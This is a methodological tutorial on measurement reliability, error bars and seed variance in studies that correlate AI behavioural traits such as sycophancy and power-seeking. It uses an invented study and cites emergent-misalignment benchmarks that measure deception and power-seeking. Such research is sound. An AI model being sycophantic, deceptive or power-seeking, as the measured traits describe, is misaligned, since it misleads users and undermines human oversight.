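If the number of variants is fixed, unreliable scores raise the minimum detectable correlation. With 100 variants, the minimum is 0.28 for perfectly reliable scores, 0.40 for reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.55 for reliabilities of 0.5. With 24 variants and reliabilities of 0.5, a study would have less than 80% power even if the two traits were perfectly correlated.

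### Estimating reliability

The team can estimate reliability from answers it already has. It splits the 200 sycophancy questions into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, scores each variant on each half, and correlates the two scores across variants. Questions that share a scenario should go into the same half, because otherwise the quirks of that scenario will look like real agreement.

This split-half correlation estimates the reliability of a 100-question test, which is lower than that of the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one to the other. If a test has reliability R, a test with K times as many questions of the same kind has reliability

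R_K = K × R / [1 + (K − 1) × R]

For two halves, K is 2. If the sycophancy half-scores correlate at 0.55, the full test has a reliability of 1.10/1.55, or 0.71. If the power-seeking half-scores correlate at 0.28, the full test has a reliability of 0.44.

The same formula predicts how much adding questions would raise reliability. A textbook chapter on AI evaluation, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, gives the example of a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80, which rises to 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes about four times as many questions, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many. The new questions have to be as varied as the old ones, since paraphrases would repeat the quirks of the originals.

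In the invented study, the trait scores have reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.44, so detecting a true correlation of 0.3 takes about 280 variants. Asking 800 questions per trait instead of 200 would raise the reliabilities to 0.91 and 0.76 and reduce the number of variants to 125. Which option is cheaper depends on the relative cost of training and evaluation. However, better measurement can't replace variants altogether. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) correlated two chemical signals across five samples of fish extract. With one measurement per sample, r could fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Averaging up to ten measurements per sample narrowed the range, but it remained wide because there were still only five samples.

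#### Repeating the evaluation

Another way to estimate reliability is to evaluate every variant twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation reflects randomness in the answers and the grading, and also in the choice of questions if the second run uses new ones. Either way, it doesn't reflect randomness in training, because both runs test the same trained models.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used both split halves and repeated runs to measure the reliability of scales on which language models describe themselves. Split-half reliabilities ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, and scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. According to the paper, the agreement between runs shows that scores are stable for those 25 models, but not that the scales would work the same way for new ones.

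Repeating the evaluation with a different judge also tests whether the scores depend on the judge. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) used two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, to rate the personality a model expressed under 54 combinations of instructions, with 20 dialogues for each. The judges' average ratings of openness correlated at 0.759. If the two judges were equally reliable and their errors were independent, each set of ratings would have a reliability of about 0.76.

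#### Estimating reliability from a few variants

Small studies can't estimate reliability precisely, because a split-half correlation varies by chance as much as any other correlation. With ten variants, a split-half correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86, which is too wide to show whether the scores are reliable.

The standard error of each variant's score provides another estimate. The average squared standard error is the part of the variance that comes from measurement, so

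reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the observed scores)

Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same subtraction to separate real differences between models from estimation error. In the table of ten variants, the variance is 30.7 for sycophancy scores and 16 for power-seeking scores. If every score has a standard error of 3 points, the reliabilities are 1 − 9/30.7 and 1 − 9/16, or 0.71 and 0.44. The squared standard error in the numerator is fairly precise even with ten variants, because each standard error comes from hundreds of answers, but the score variance in the denominator is still uncertain.

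### The same test can be reliable for one group of models and not another

In this example, the sycophancy and power-seeking scores both have a standard error of 3 points. Power-seeking has lower reliability only because the variants differ less on it.

Reliability is therefore a property of a set of scores, not of a test. If the team gave the same power-seeking test to a mixed group of released models whose true values had a standard deviation of 15 points, the reliability would be 225/(225 + 9), or 0.96. For the ten variants, whose true values have a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points, it is 0.44. The very high reliabilities across 25 models may likewise not hold for variants of a single base model. Nimon and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that a reliability quoted from a test manual or an earlier study applies to their own data.

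Hedge and colleagues found a similar problem with well-known psychology experiments. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The slowdown is so consistent that every attempt in a large replication project reproduced it. But when Hedge's team gave students this and six other standard tasks twice, three weeks apart, the reliabilities averaged about 0.45. Experimenters had favoured tasks that affect everyone similarly, which makes the tasks poor for ranking people.

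An AI evaluation can have the same weakness. All ten variants scored at least 11 points above the base model on sycophancy, far more than measurement error could explain, so the test clearly shows that fine-tuning raised sycophancy. But variants F and G differ by only one point, so their order is little better than a guess.

Reliability also falls sharply when a test is too easy or too hard for the whole group. If nearly every variant refuses every opportunity to seek power, the small differences between them are mostly noise. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in capability benchmarks, which can't distinguish the best models once those models can answer every question. Choosing questions on which the variants differ fixes this.

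Scores calculated as differences are especially prone to low reliability. A sycophancy test might take how often a variant endorses a claim after the user has endorsed it, and subtract how often it does so when asked neutrally. Suppose both rates have a reliability of 0.8 and the same variance, and they correlate at 0.7 across variants. The difference then has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), which is only 0.33. Subtracting removes most of the real variation, because the two rates share it, but keeps the errors of both. The subtraction may still be needed, since a variant that endorses everything isn't necessarily sycophantic.

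A team could raise reliability by choosing recipes that produce more extreme variants, but this would also change the population. The true correlation among extreme variants may differ from that among ordinary ones.

### Correcting an observed correlation

Turning Spearman's formula around gives an estimate of the true correlation:

corrected correlation = r / √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

If both trait scores have a reliability of 0.7, correcting an observed correlation of 0.21 for attenuation gives 0.21/0.7, or 0.30. This correction is useful for comparing studies whose tests differ in reliability, since the same true correlation would produce a different observed correlation in each.

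Correcting the correlation for unreliable scores doesn't restore lost power, because it widens the confidence interval in proportion to the estimate. With 85 variants, an observed correlation of 0.21 has a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.41. Dividing by 0.7 raises the upper end to 0.58 but leaves the lower end just below zero, so the result is still not significant. With 176 variants, the corrected interval runs from 0.09 to 0.50, whereas an observed correlation of 0.30 with perfectly reliable scores would have an interval from 0.16 to 0.43.

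Comparing a corrected correlation with the usual significance threshold therefore produces too many significant results. In Hedge and colleagues' data, the correlation between two measures of self-control was 0.14 and rose to 0.25 after correction. An ordinary correlation of 0.25 would be significant with about 100 people, but the corrected value is as uncertain as the 0.14 it came from. Hedge and colleagues present the corrected values as an illustration, not as a basis for significance tests.

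Stretching the interval also treats the two reliabilities as known, although they are estimates. *Correction for attenuation*, a short review of the methods, describes this common shortcut as crude but fairly accurate in large samples. For a small study, the team could use a bootstrap, which means drawing variants at random with replacement, recalculating r and both reliabilities, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the corrected correlation varies.

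If the reliabilities are low, the correction can produce impossible values. A simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* used realistic psychological data with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1. Researchers often round such values down to 1, but the rounded values aren't good evidence of a perfect correlation.

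Underestimating reliability also makes the correction too large. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in a comparison of correlations between questionnaire scales in humans and language models. When the analysis used 16 short subscales instead of the full scales, the estimated reliabilities were too low, so the correction inflated the human correlations.

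If teams report only significant results, the reported correlations will tend to be too high, and correcting them for unreliability increases the error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, both trait scores have a reliability of 0.5, and the study has 24 variants. The observed correlation is 0.15 on average, but it must be at least 0.40 to be significant. A team that corrects a significant result for unreliability will therefore report a correlation of at least 0.8.

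The full correction overstates how well sycophancy would work as a warning sign, because a tester would have to predict a variant's true power-seeking from a measured sycophancy score, which contains error. The correlation for that prediction is estimated by dividing r by the square root of the power-seeking reliability alone. With an observed r of 0.21 and a reliability of 0.7 for each trait, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.30.

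### Errors that affect both scores

So far we have assumed that the errors in the two scores are independent. In practice, the same judge often grades both traits, sometimes on the same answers or in the same call, as in the audit of Gemini models. Anything that distorts its score for one trait may then distort its score for the other. Nimon and colleagues list similar situations in psychology, such as tests that people take on the same occasion or that share questions.

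If the errors correlate with each other at ρₑ but are unrelated to the true values, the attenuation formula gains a second term:

expected observed correlation = ρ × √(Rₓ × Rᵧ) + ρₑ × √[(1 − Rₓ) × (1 − Rᵧ)]

When both reliabilities equal R, this simplifies to R × ρ + (1 − R) × ρₑ, a weighted average of the true correlation and the error correlation. Measurement error therefore pulls the observed correlation towards ρₑ, and towards zero only if the errors are independent.

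#### A correlation made entirely of noise

Suppose sycophancy and power-seeking are unrelated across variants, but fine-tuning has made some variants write more confidently than others. The judge grades confident answers higher on both traits, whatever their content. The variance of each score might divide as follows.

| Part of the score | Variance | Covariance between the two traits |
|---|---|---|
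| True value | 50 | 0 |
| Judge's reaction to confident writing | 30 | 30 |
| Independent error | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 |

The observed correlation is 30/100, or 0.30. The formula gives the same answer. Each reliability is 0.5, and the two traits share 30 of the 50 units of error variance, so ρₑ is 0.6 and the second term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

A study of 85 such variants would find a significant correlation about 80% of the time, even though the traits are unrelated. Adding variants makes this mistake more likely, because the judge's bias is easier to detect in a larger study. Asking more questions doesn't help either, because the writing style that biases the judge's scores is present in every answer.

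Comparing split halves doesn't reveal this problem, because the judge's reaction to confident writing raises a variant's score on both halves and so looks like a real difference between variants. The estimated reliability is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the correction for attenuation raises the false correlation from 0.30 to 0.38. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that reliability analysis detects only random error, so a biased judge can look perfectly reliable.

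Shared errors can also hide or reverse a real correlation. If the true correlation in this example were −0.3, the observed one would be −0.15 + 0.30, or 0.15. Errors can also be negatively correlated. Saccenti and colleagues describe chemical analyses that divide a fixed total between two overlapping signals, so that overestimating one means underestimating the other. A judge that must choose one main failing for each answer could similarly create negatively correlated errors in two trait scores.

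#### Shared errors in real data

Nimon and colleagues analysed average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, for 13 states. They treated each state's long-run average as its true score and the 2011 score's deviation from it as error. States that did unusually badly in writing that year also tended to do unusually badly in reading, so the errors in the two subjects correlated at 0.84. The true correlation between the subjects was 0.91 and the observed one was 0.90, so there was hardly any attenuation. Spearman's correction, with reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.65, would have given an impossible correlation of 1.33. Most of the difference came from errors that correlated with the true scores. Such correlations should average out to zero in large samples, but they can matter with only 13 states or 13 variants.

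Reusing the same answers can also create shared errors. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested whether putting irrelevant text before a question changes a language model's accuracy most when the model is already uncertain about that question. They estimated both the uncertainty and the change in accuracy partly from the same answers, so a chance run of wrong answers affected both. One raw estimate of the rank correlation was 0.66, but it fell to 0.21 when they used separate answers for the two quantities. The observations were 1,690 questions, not models, but shared errors can inflate a correlation across models in the same way when two trait scores come from one set of answers.

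#### Separating the errors

Besides using separate questions and judge calls for each trait, a team with two evaluation runs can correlate sycophancy in one run with power-seeking in the other. Chance events within a run then can't affect both scores. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of gene activity in yeast, combines all four correlations between two measurements of one quantity and two of another, then divides by the reliabilities calculated from the same measurements. If scores from the same run share errors, the team should use only the two correlations between different runs.

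None of this removes a judge's consistent reaction to a variant's style. For that, the team needs a second judge, preferably from a different developer. Each judge grades both traits. The team then compares the correlation within a judge, where both traits' scores come from the same judge, to the correlation between judges, where for example one grades sycophancy and the other grades power-seeking. In the invented example, the correlation within the biased judge is 0.30. If the other judge ignores confident writing, the correlation between judges is zero on average. Psychologists call this comparison a multitrait-multimethod design.

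Two judges may still share a bias, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends checking judges against human grades. For a correlation study, the human-graded answers should come from many variants, because the harmful biases favour some variants over others. Fifty graded answers from one variant could show that the judge is too harsh on average, but not whether it is harsher on that variant than on the rest.

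## Error bars for one variant's trait score

The reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.44 in the invented study came from a standard error of 3 points for each trait score. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and charts show it as an error bar, a line extending above and below the score. A team can calculate standard errors from the grades it already has. But the simplest formula treats related questions as independent, leaves out consistent judging mistakes, and overstates the error that matters for a correlation.

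### What an error bar means

Variant G scored 52 on sycophancy and variant F scored 51. If the team wrote 200 new questions of the same kind and ran the test again, both scores would change, and F might score higher. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, indicates how large such changes could be. If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the variant's true value.

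This interpretation assumes that the questions represent a larger set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from an unlimited pool of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov, the US standards agency NIST calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". Trait studies are nearly always about the wider pool, because researchers want to know how a variant treats users in general, not in 200 particular conversations.

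Miller shows why error bars matter with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on a mathematics test, while Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a programming test and on a multilingual one. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions and the programming test has only 164. Once Miller adds error bars, only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, although a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

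### Calculating the standard error

Miller writes the grade on question i as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average grade the model would get by answering question i many times, and εᵢ is the chance deviation of the answer it actually gave. The standard error of the average over n questions is

SE = √[Var(s) / n]

If each answer either shows the trait or doesn't, and a share p of the answers show it, this becomes √[p(1 − p)/n].

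Suppose the judge in the invented study gives every answer either 0 or 100, so a trait score is the percentage of answers that show the trait. A sycophancy score of 50 then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points, and a 95% interval from 43 to 57. Eight of the ten variants have scores inside that interval.

#### Questions that share a source

The formula assumes that the team drew each question independently. Trait evaluations often break this assumption, for example when they include several questions about one scenario or ten versions of each question written by a language model. A variant tends to respond similarly to related questions, so another version of an existing question adds less information than a new question.

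Clustered standard errors correct for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If grades within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays about the same. If the grades within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 10% larger than the simple one.

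Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing test questions from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many versions of each problem template. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. Confidence intervals that ignored the templates were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

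With m questions per source, and a correlation c between grades on questions from the same source, the standard error grows by a factor of about √[1 + (m − 1)c]. Qiu estimated c at 0.74 from separate pilot data, which gives a factor of 2.77 for ten versions. Multiplying the simple standard error of 3.4 points by this factor gives 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Even with a weaker correlation of 0.2, the 200 sycophancy questions would carry only as much information as 71 independent questions if they came from 20 scenarios with ten questions each.

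Clustered methods fail when there are very few clusters. When Qiu resampled whole sources, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. On a coding benchmark, they contained it 53% of the time with two sources and never with one. Estimating c from earlier results and using it to widen the simple interval worked much better.

Several answers to the same question also form a cluster. Domingues and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and calculated their intervals by resampling questions rather than answers, which avoids treating the ten answers as independent.

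#### Comparing two variants

To test whether G is more sycophantic than F, the team needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. Both variants answered the same questions, so an unusually provocative set would raise both scores and leave the difference nearly unchanged. Combining the two variants' standard errors as √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, would therefore overstate the error in the difference.

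Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's grade from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of the average difference. The result equals

SE(paired) = √[SE_A² + SE_B² − 2c × SE_A × SE_B]

where c is now the correlation between the two models' grades across questions. If c is 0.27 for F and G, the paired standard error is 4.2 points.

This also determines how many questions a test needs to distinguish two models. For 80% power to detect a difference of δ, Miller's formula is

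n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(difference on one question) / δ²

In Miller's example, the variance is 1/9 and δ is 3 percentage points, so n is about 969. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. Here n is the number of questions needed to compare two models, not the number of variants needed to detect a correlation.

With 200 questions and a paired standard error of 4.2 points, the invented study can reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between two variants. Only six of the 45 pairs differ that much on sycophancy. The correlation study can still work without establishing which variant in each pair is more sycophantic, as long as real differences between variants make up enough of the variance in scores. Reliability measures this share of the variance.

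### From error bars to reliability

A team can estimate reliability by comparing the squared standard errors with the variance of the variants' scores. If all the variants answer the same questions, the ordinary standard error is too large for this purpose, because it includes variation from drawing provocative or mild questions by chance. This variation shifts all the scores by about the same amount, so it doesn't affect a correlation.

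Paired standard errors exclude the shared shift. The difference between two variants contains the remaining error of both, so the error variance for one variant is half the squared paired standard error. In the invented study, the squared paired standard errors average 18 for each trait, so the error variance is 9, which matches the 3-point standard error used earlier.

| | Sycophancy | Power-seeking |
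|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ten scores | 30.7 | 16.0 |
| Average squared ordinary standard error | 12.4 | 11.3 |
| Half the average squared paired standard error | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Reliability from ordinary standard errors | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Reliability from paired standard errors | 0.71 | 0.44 |

A team that mistakenly used ordinary standard errors would conclude that it needed almost 500 variants, instead of 280, to detect a true correlation of 0.3.

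The ordinary standard error is correct if each variant answers its own random set of questions. Differences between the sets then add to the spread of the variants' scores. The variances would rise to about 34.1 for sycophancy and 18.3 for power-seeking, and the reliabilities would fall from 0.71 to 0.64 and from 0.44 to 0.38. Giving every variant the same questions therefore improves the study without adding questions. If the questions come in clusters, the team should cluster the paired standard errors as well, because some variants may respond to a particular scenario differently from the others.

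### More questions or more answers to each question

A team can reduce the error by adding questions or by having each variant answer the same questions several times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much each could help. Wang separates answer noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from question noise, which arises because the test contains one set of questions rather than another. Their variances add up:

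total variance = question variance + answer variance

Collecting K answers to each question divides the answer variance by K but doesn't change the question variance, which limits the benefit for a single model. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can't exceed two thirds however many answers are collected.

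Pairing removes much of the question noise, so repeated answers help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Wang analysed millions of graded answers from many pairs of models and found that answer noise was usually larger than the question noise that remained after pairing. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from answers. For two coding models trained from the same checkpoint, the case most like variants of a single base model, the standard error from questions was about one sixth of that from answers.

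For two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a 164-question programming test, Wang calculates that a difference must be at least 12 points to be significant without pairing, and at least 8 points with it. Averaging over many answers as well lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Suppose the MATH500 ratio applies to the invented study, so that the standard error from questions is half the standard error from answers. The variance from questions is then a quarter of the variance from answers, so questions contribute 1.8 of the 9 units of error variance and answers contribute 7.2.

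| Test for each trait | Error variance | Reliability of sycophancy | Reliability of power-seeking | Variants for a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one answer each | 9.0 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 280 |
| 200 questions, four answers each | 3.6 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 152 |
| 800 questions, one answer each | 2.25 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 125 |

New questions reduce both kinds of noise, so 800 different questions are better than four answers to each of 200. But collecting four answers per question gives most of the benefit and doesn't require anyone to write 600 more questions as varied as the originals.

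All of Wang's data come from tests with correct and incorrect answers, so the ratio may differ for traits. A team can measure it in a pilot by having each variant answer every question at least twice. Averaging a few answers still leaves some answer noise, which the analyst has to subtract when estimating the question noise. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang found that skipping this correction produced errors of about 70% in the paired question variance.

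Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is not a substitute for sampling several answers to each question. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer, so the answer variance disappears but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question stays at 1/4, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it. Similarly, Wang found that on the coding test CRUXEval, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total. A low temperature also changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to each option, which eliminates answer noise without changing the temperature.

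### Small tests and rare behaviour

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent grades approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It fails most obviously for extreme scores. If a variant never seeks power in 200 questions, p is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the error bar has no width, even though the variant might still seek power on other questions.

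Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% intervals also fail at ordinary scores. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test results from each for tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

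They recommend two alternatives for yes-or-no grades, both available in standard software. The Wilson interval pulls the estimate towards 50% and never has zero width. A Bayesian interval is calculated by treating all rates as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. If k of n answers show the trait, the true rate has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For the variant with no power-seeking in 200 answers, both intervals run from about 0 to just under 2%. *Don't Pass@𝑘* extends the Bayesian approach to rubrics with several grades.

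Accurate error bars are harder to get when questions are clustered. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors were also too small on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

How much the choice of interval matters depends on the scores. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual intervals work with thousands of questions, but they decline to name a cutoff because it would vary between evaluations. Wang replies that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. The choice makes a practical difference for a rare trait, but not for a score of 50% on 200 questions, where the usual interval and the Wilson interval both run from 43% to 57%.

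Rare behaviour affects the reliability estimate less than it affects the individual intervals. If the variance formula divides by n − 1 rather than n, the squared standard error is correct on average even then. Some variants get a standard error of zero because they happened not to show the trait, and others get one that is too large because they showed it more often than usual. These mistakes tend to cancel across variants, but may not cancel well if there are only a few.

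### How much error the judge adds

The standard error already includes an LLM judge's random mistakes, because they make the grades vary more from question to question, but it doesn't include consistent mistakes. The appendix to EMERGE, the benchmark from Domingues and colleagues, describes both kinds in unusual detail.

The benchmark uses two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini. To validate them, Domingues and colleagues had one person label 425 answers. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges agreed with this person on whether an answer was misaligned. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results on the held-out test portion of these answers.

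| Behaviour | Llama judge and human | GPT judge and human |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Abusive content | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Each behaviour has only 14 to 32 labelled answers, so the individual figures are imprecise. The Llama judge's 0.61 for sycophancy has a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.86. The labelled set also over-represents difficult cases, such as answers that earlier judges had disagreed on. But when Domingues and colleagues reweighted an earlier part of the set to match the full collection of answers, agreement fell for both judges, although that estimate had an effective sample size of only about 35 answers.

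The judges agreed with each other (average kappa 0.80 over nearly five million answers) more than they agreed with the human labels. The judges may share some mistakes, or the human labels may contain mistakes. Either way, the disagreement between two judges is not a safe estimate of their total error.

The choice of judge affected scores more than the error bars reflect. Each base model's overall score measures how much more misaligned it became after fine-tuning, averaged over two judges. For Ministral 3 14B, the Llama judge alone gave 0.551 and the GPT judge 0.579, while the 95% interval for their average was 0.560 to 0.569. For four of the eight base models, both judges' individual scores fell outside the published interval. The interval covers only uncertainty from the questions, with this pair of judges held fixed, so a different pair could easily produce a score outside it.

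The ranking was much more stable, and both judges put the eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of the cutoffs for counting an answer as coherent and as misaligned, and the order never changed by more than a swap of two neighbouring models. The scores varied more. Across the combinations, each model's score had a standard deviation of 3% to 12% of its average, excluding one model that scored almost zero.

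This stability is encouraging for correlation studies, because r doesn't change when a judge or cutoff raises all scores in the same proportion. But the eight models were easy to rank, with scores from 0.001 to 0.565. All the swaps were among four models that scored between 0.197 and 0.236, and variants of a single base model may be just as close together.

The same data show how error bars that omit some sources of error can overstate reliability. On anti-human sentiment, which includes acquiring power, the eight models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.146. Their intervals imply a typical standard error of about 0.003, which gives a reliability above 0.999. But each score is an average over thirteen fine-tuned variants, and the intervals cover only the choice of questions. They exclude the choice of judge and, as Domingues and colleagues acknowledge, differences between training seeds.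 Including these errors would lower the reliability, as would replacing the eight base models with more similar variants.

### Objections to error bars, and current practice

The basic error bar takes seconds to calculate, and Bowyer and colleagues say that even the more demanding Bayesian methods take negligible computation compared with running the evaluation. But measuring the remaining sources of error can take a lot of computing time. Domingues and colleagues trained each of their 104 combinations of model and data only once, because using several seeds for each would have required substantially more computing time.

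Error bars also take up space, since a table of 24 variants and 24 traits would need 576 of them. Miller's format puts the standard error in parentheses below each score, whereas *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals as the default. Wang offers a way to shorten large tables of correctness tests, where one typical value per evaluation can replace a separate error bar for every comparison because the paired standard error for two models of similar accuracy is usually close to √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the sycophancy test, this formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 4.2 and a reliability of 0.80 instead of 0.71, so a team should check it on its own data before using it. A correlation study could then report a typical paired standard error and the reliability for each trait, and put the individual intervals in an appendix.

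A more serious concern is that a narrow error bar can make a score look more certain than it is. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard confidence intervals ignore variation from prompt phrasing. Seryakov makes a similar point in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research* about hidden biases in experimental design, which no number of extra questions would reveal.

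It is better to state which sources of error the bar includes than to leave the bar out, because without it readers can't see even the question and answer noise. Wang criticises two AI agent benchmarks on this point, Terminal-Bench for reporting only answer noise and MLE-bench for reporting total noise without fully specifying it. Statistical models can also estimate several sources of error together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, uses such models to divide the variance in results into components and estimate how difficult each question is.

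In 2024 Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer evaluations. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but Miller judged its intervals for reading tests too narrow because they ignored clustering. Adoption was still uneven in 2026, according to the conference blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the same year, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

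If a paper reports a rate and the number of questions but no error bar, readers can calculate the simple standard error. For example, a variant that shows a trait in 20% of answers to 50 independent questions has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. Readers need the grades for individual questions to calculate a paired or clustered standard error, so publishing those grades is more useful than publishing any single error bar.

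## How much two runs of the same recipe differ

An error bar calculated over questions describes only one trained model. If the team in the invented study trained variant G again with the same data and settings but a new training seed, the new model's sycophancy score might fall well outside the first one's error bar. This difference is error for a team that wants to know how recipes affect traits, but real variation for a tester who wants to use one trait of a particular model to predict another trait of the same model.

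### What the seed changes

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned several open-weight models to reason in Greek. In those runs, the seed set the random starting values of the LoRA adapter and the order of the training examples. Each training step adjusts the weights from the previous step, so a different start or order leads to different final weights. In recipes that use dropout, the seed also controls which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training.

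Asking more questions can't reveal this variation, because all the answers come from the same trained model. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) reports an example of this problem in a model fine-tuned to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. With a single seed, raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,348 cut the error rate on 1,000 test items from 4.9% to 3.9%. The improvement looked significant because its 95% interval, calculated by resampling test items, ran from 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points.

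They then retrained the model with three new seeds at each of four training sizes, from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. The average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size, and the benefit of more data disappeared. The original interval was good evidence that those two particular models differed, but not that the extra data caused the difference.

### How far scores can move

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on 1,000 Greek questions.

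| Training seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Scores from three runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range of 7.7. For several weeks, the researchers had been interpreting differences between recipes that were smaller than this range, the largest being 6.3 points. They put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points, which was too small to suggest that a run could drop this far. They interpreted the pattern as an occasional failed run rather than even scatter, though three runs are too few to tell.

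To find out how many seeds a fair comparison of two recipes would need, they used the formula

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

where n is the number of seeds for each recipe, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The 2 is there because the averages of both recipes vary. With 90% power and σ at 4.4 points, the 6.3-point difference needs about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point difference needs about 40. At 80% power, the numbers would be 8 and 30. They couldn't afford any of this.

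Instead, they compared groups of runs they already had. Six runs that used only reasoning examples averaged 73.6, while nine runs with a second phase of mixed training averaged 66.7. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008, so replication can establish a difference that no single pair of runs could. However, the runs also differed in the version of the training data. Shuffling runs only within each version raised p to 0.125, but this test had little power because only 16 arrangements were possible.

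Emergent misalignment also depends on the seed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports results for 12 open-weight models, with two seeds each. It measures how much more misaligned a model becomes, on a 10-point scale, after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The table lists the five models with a significant effect for at least one seed, and asterisks mark the significant results.

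| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
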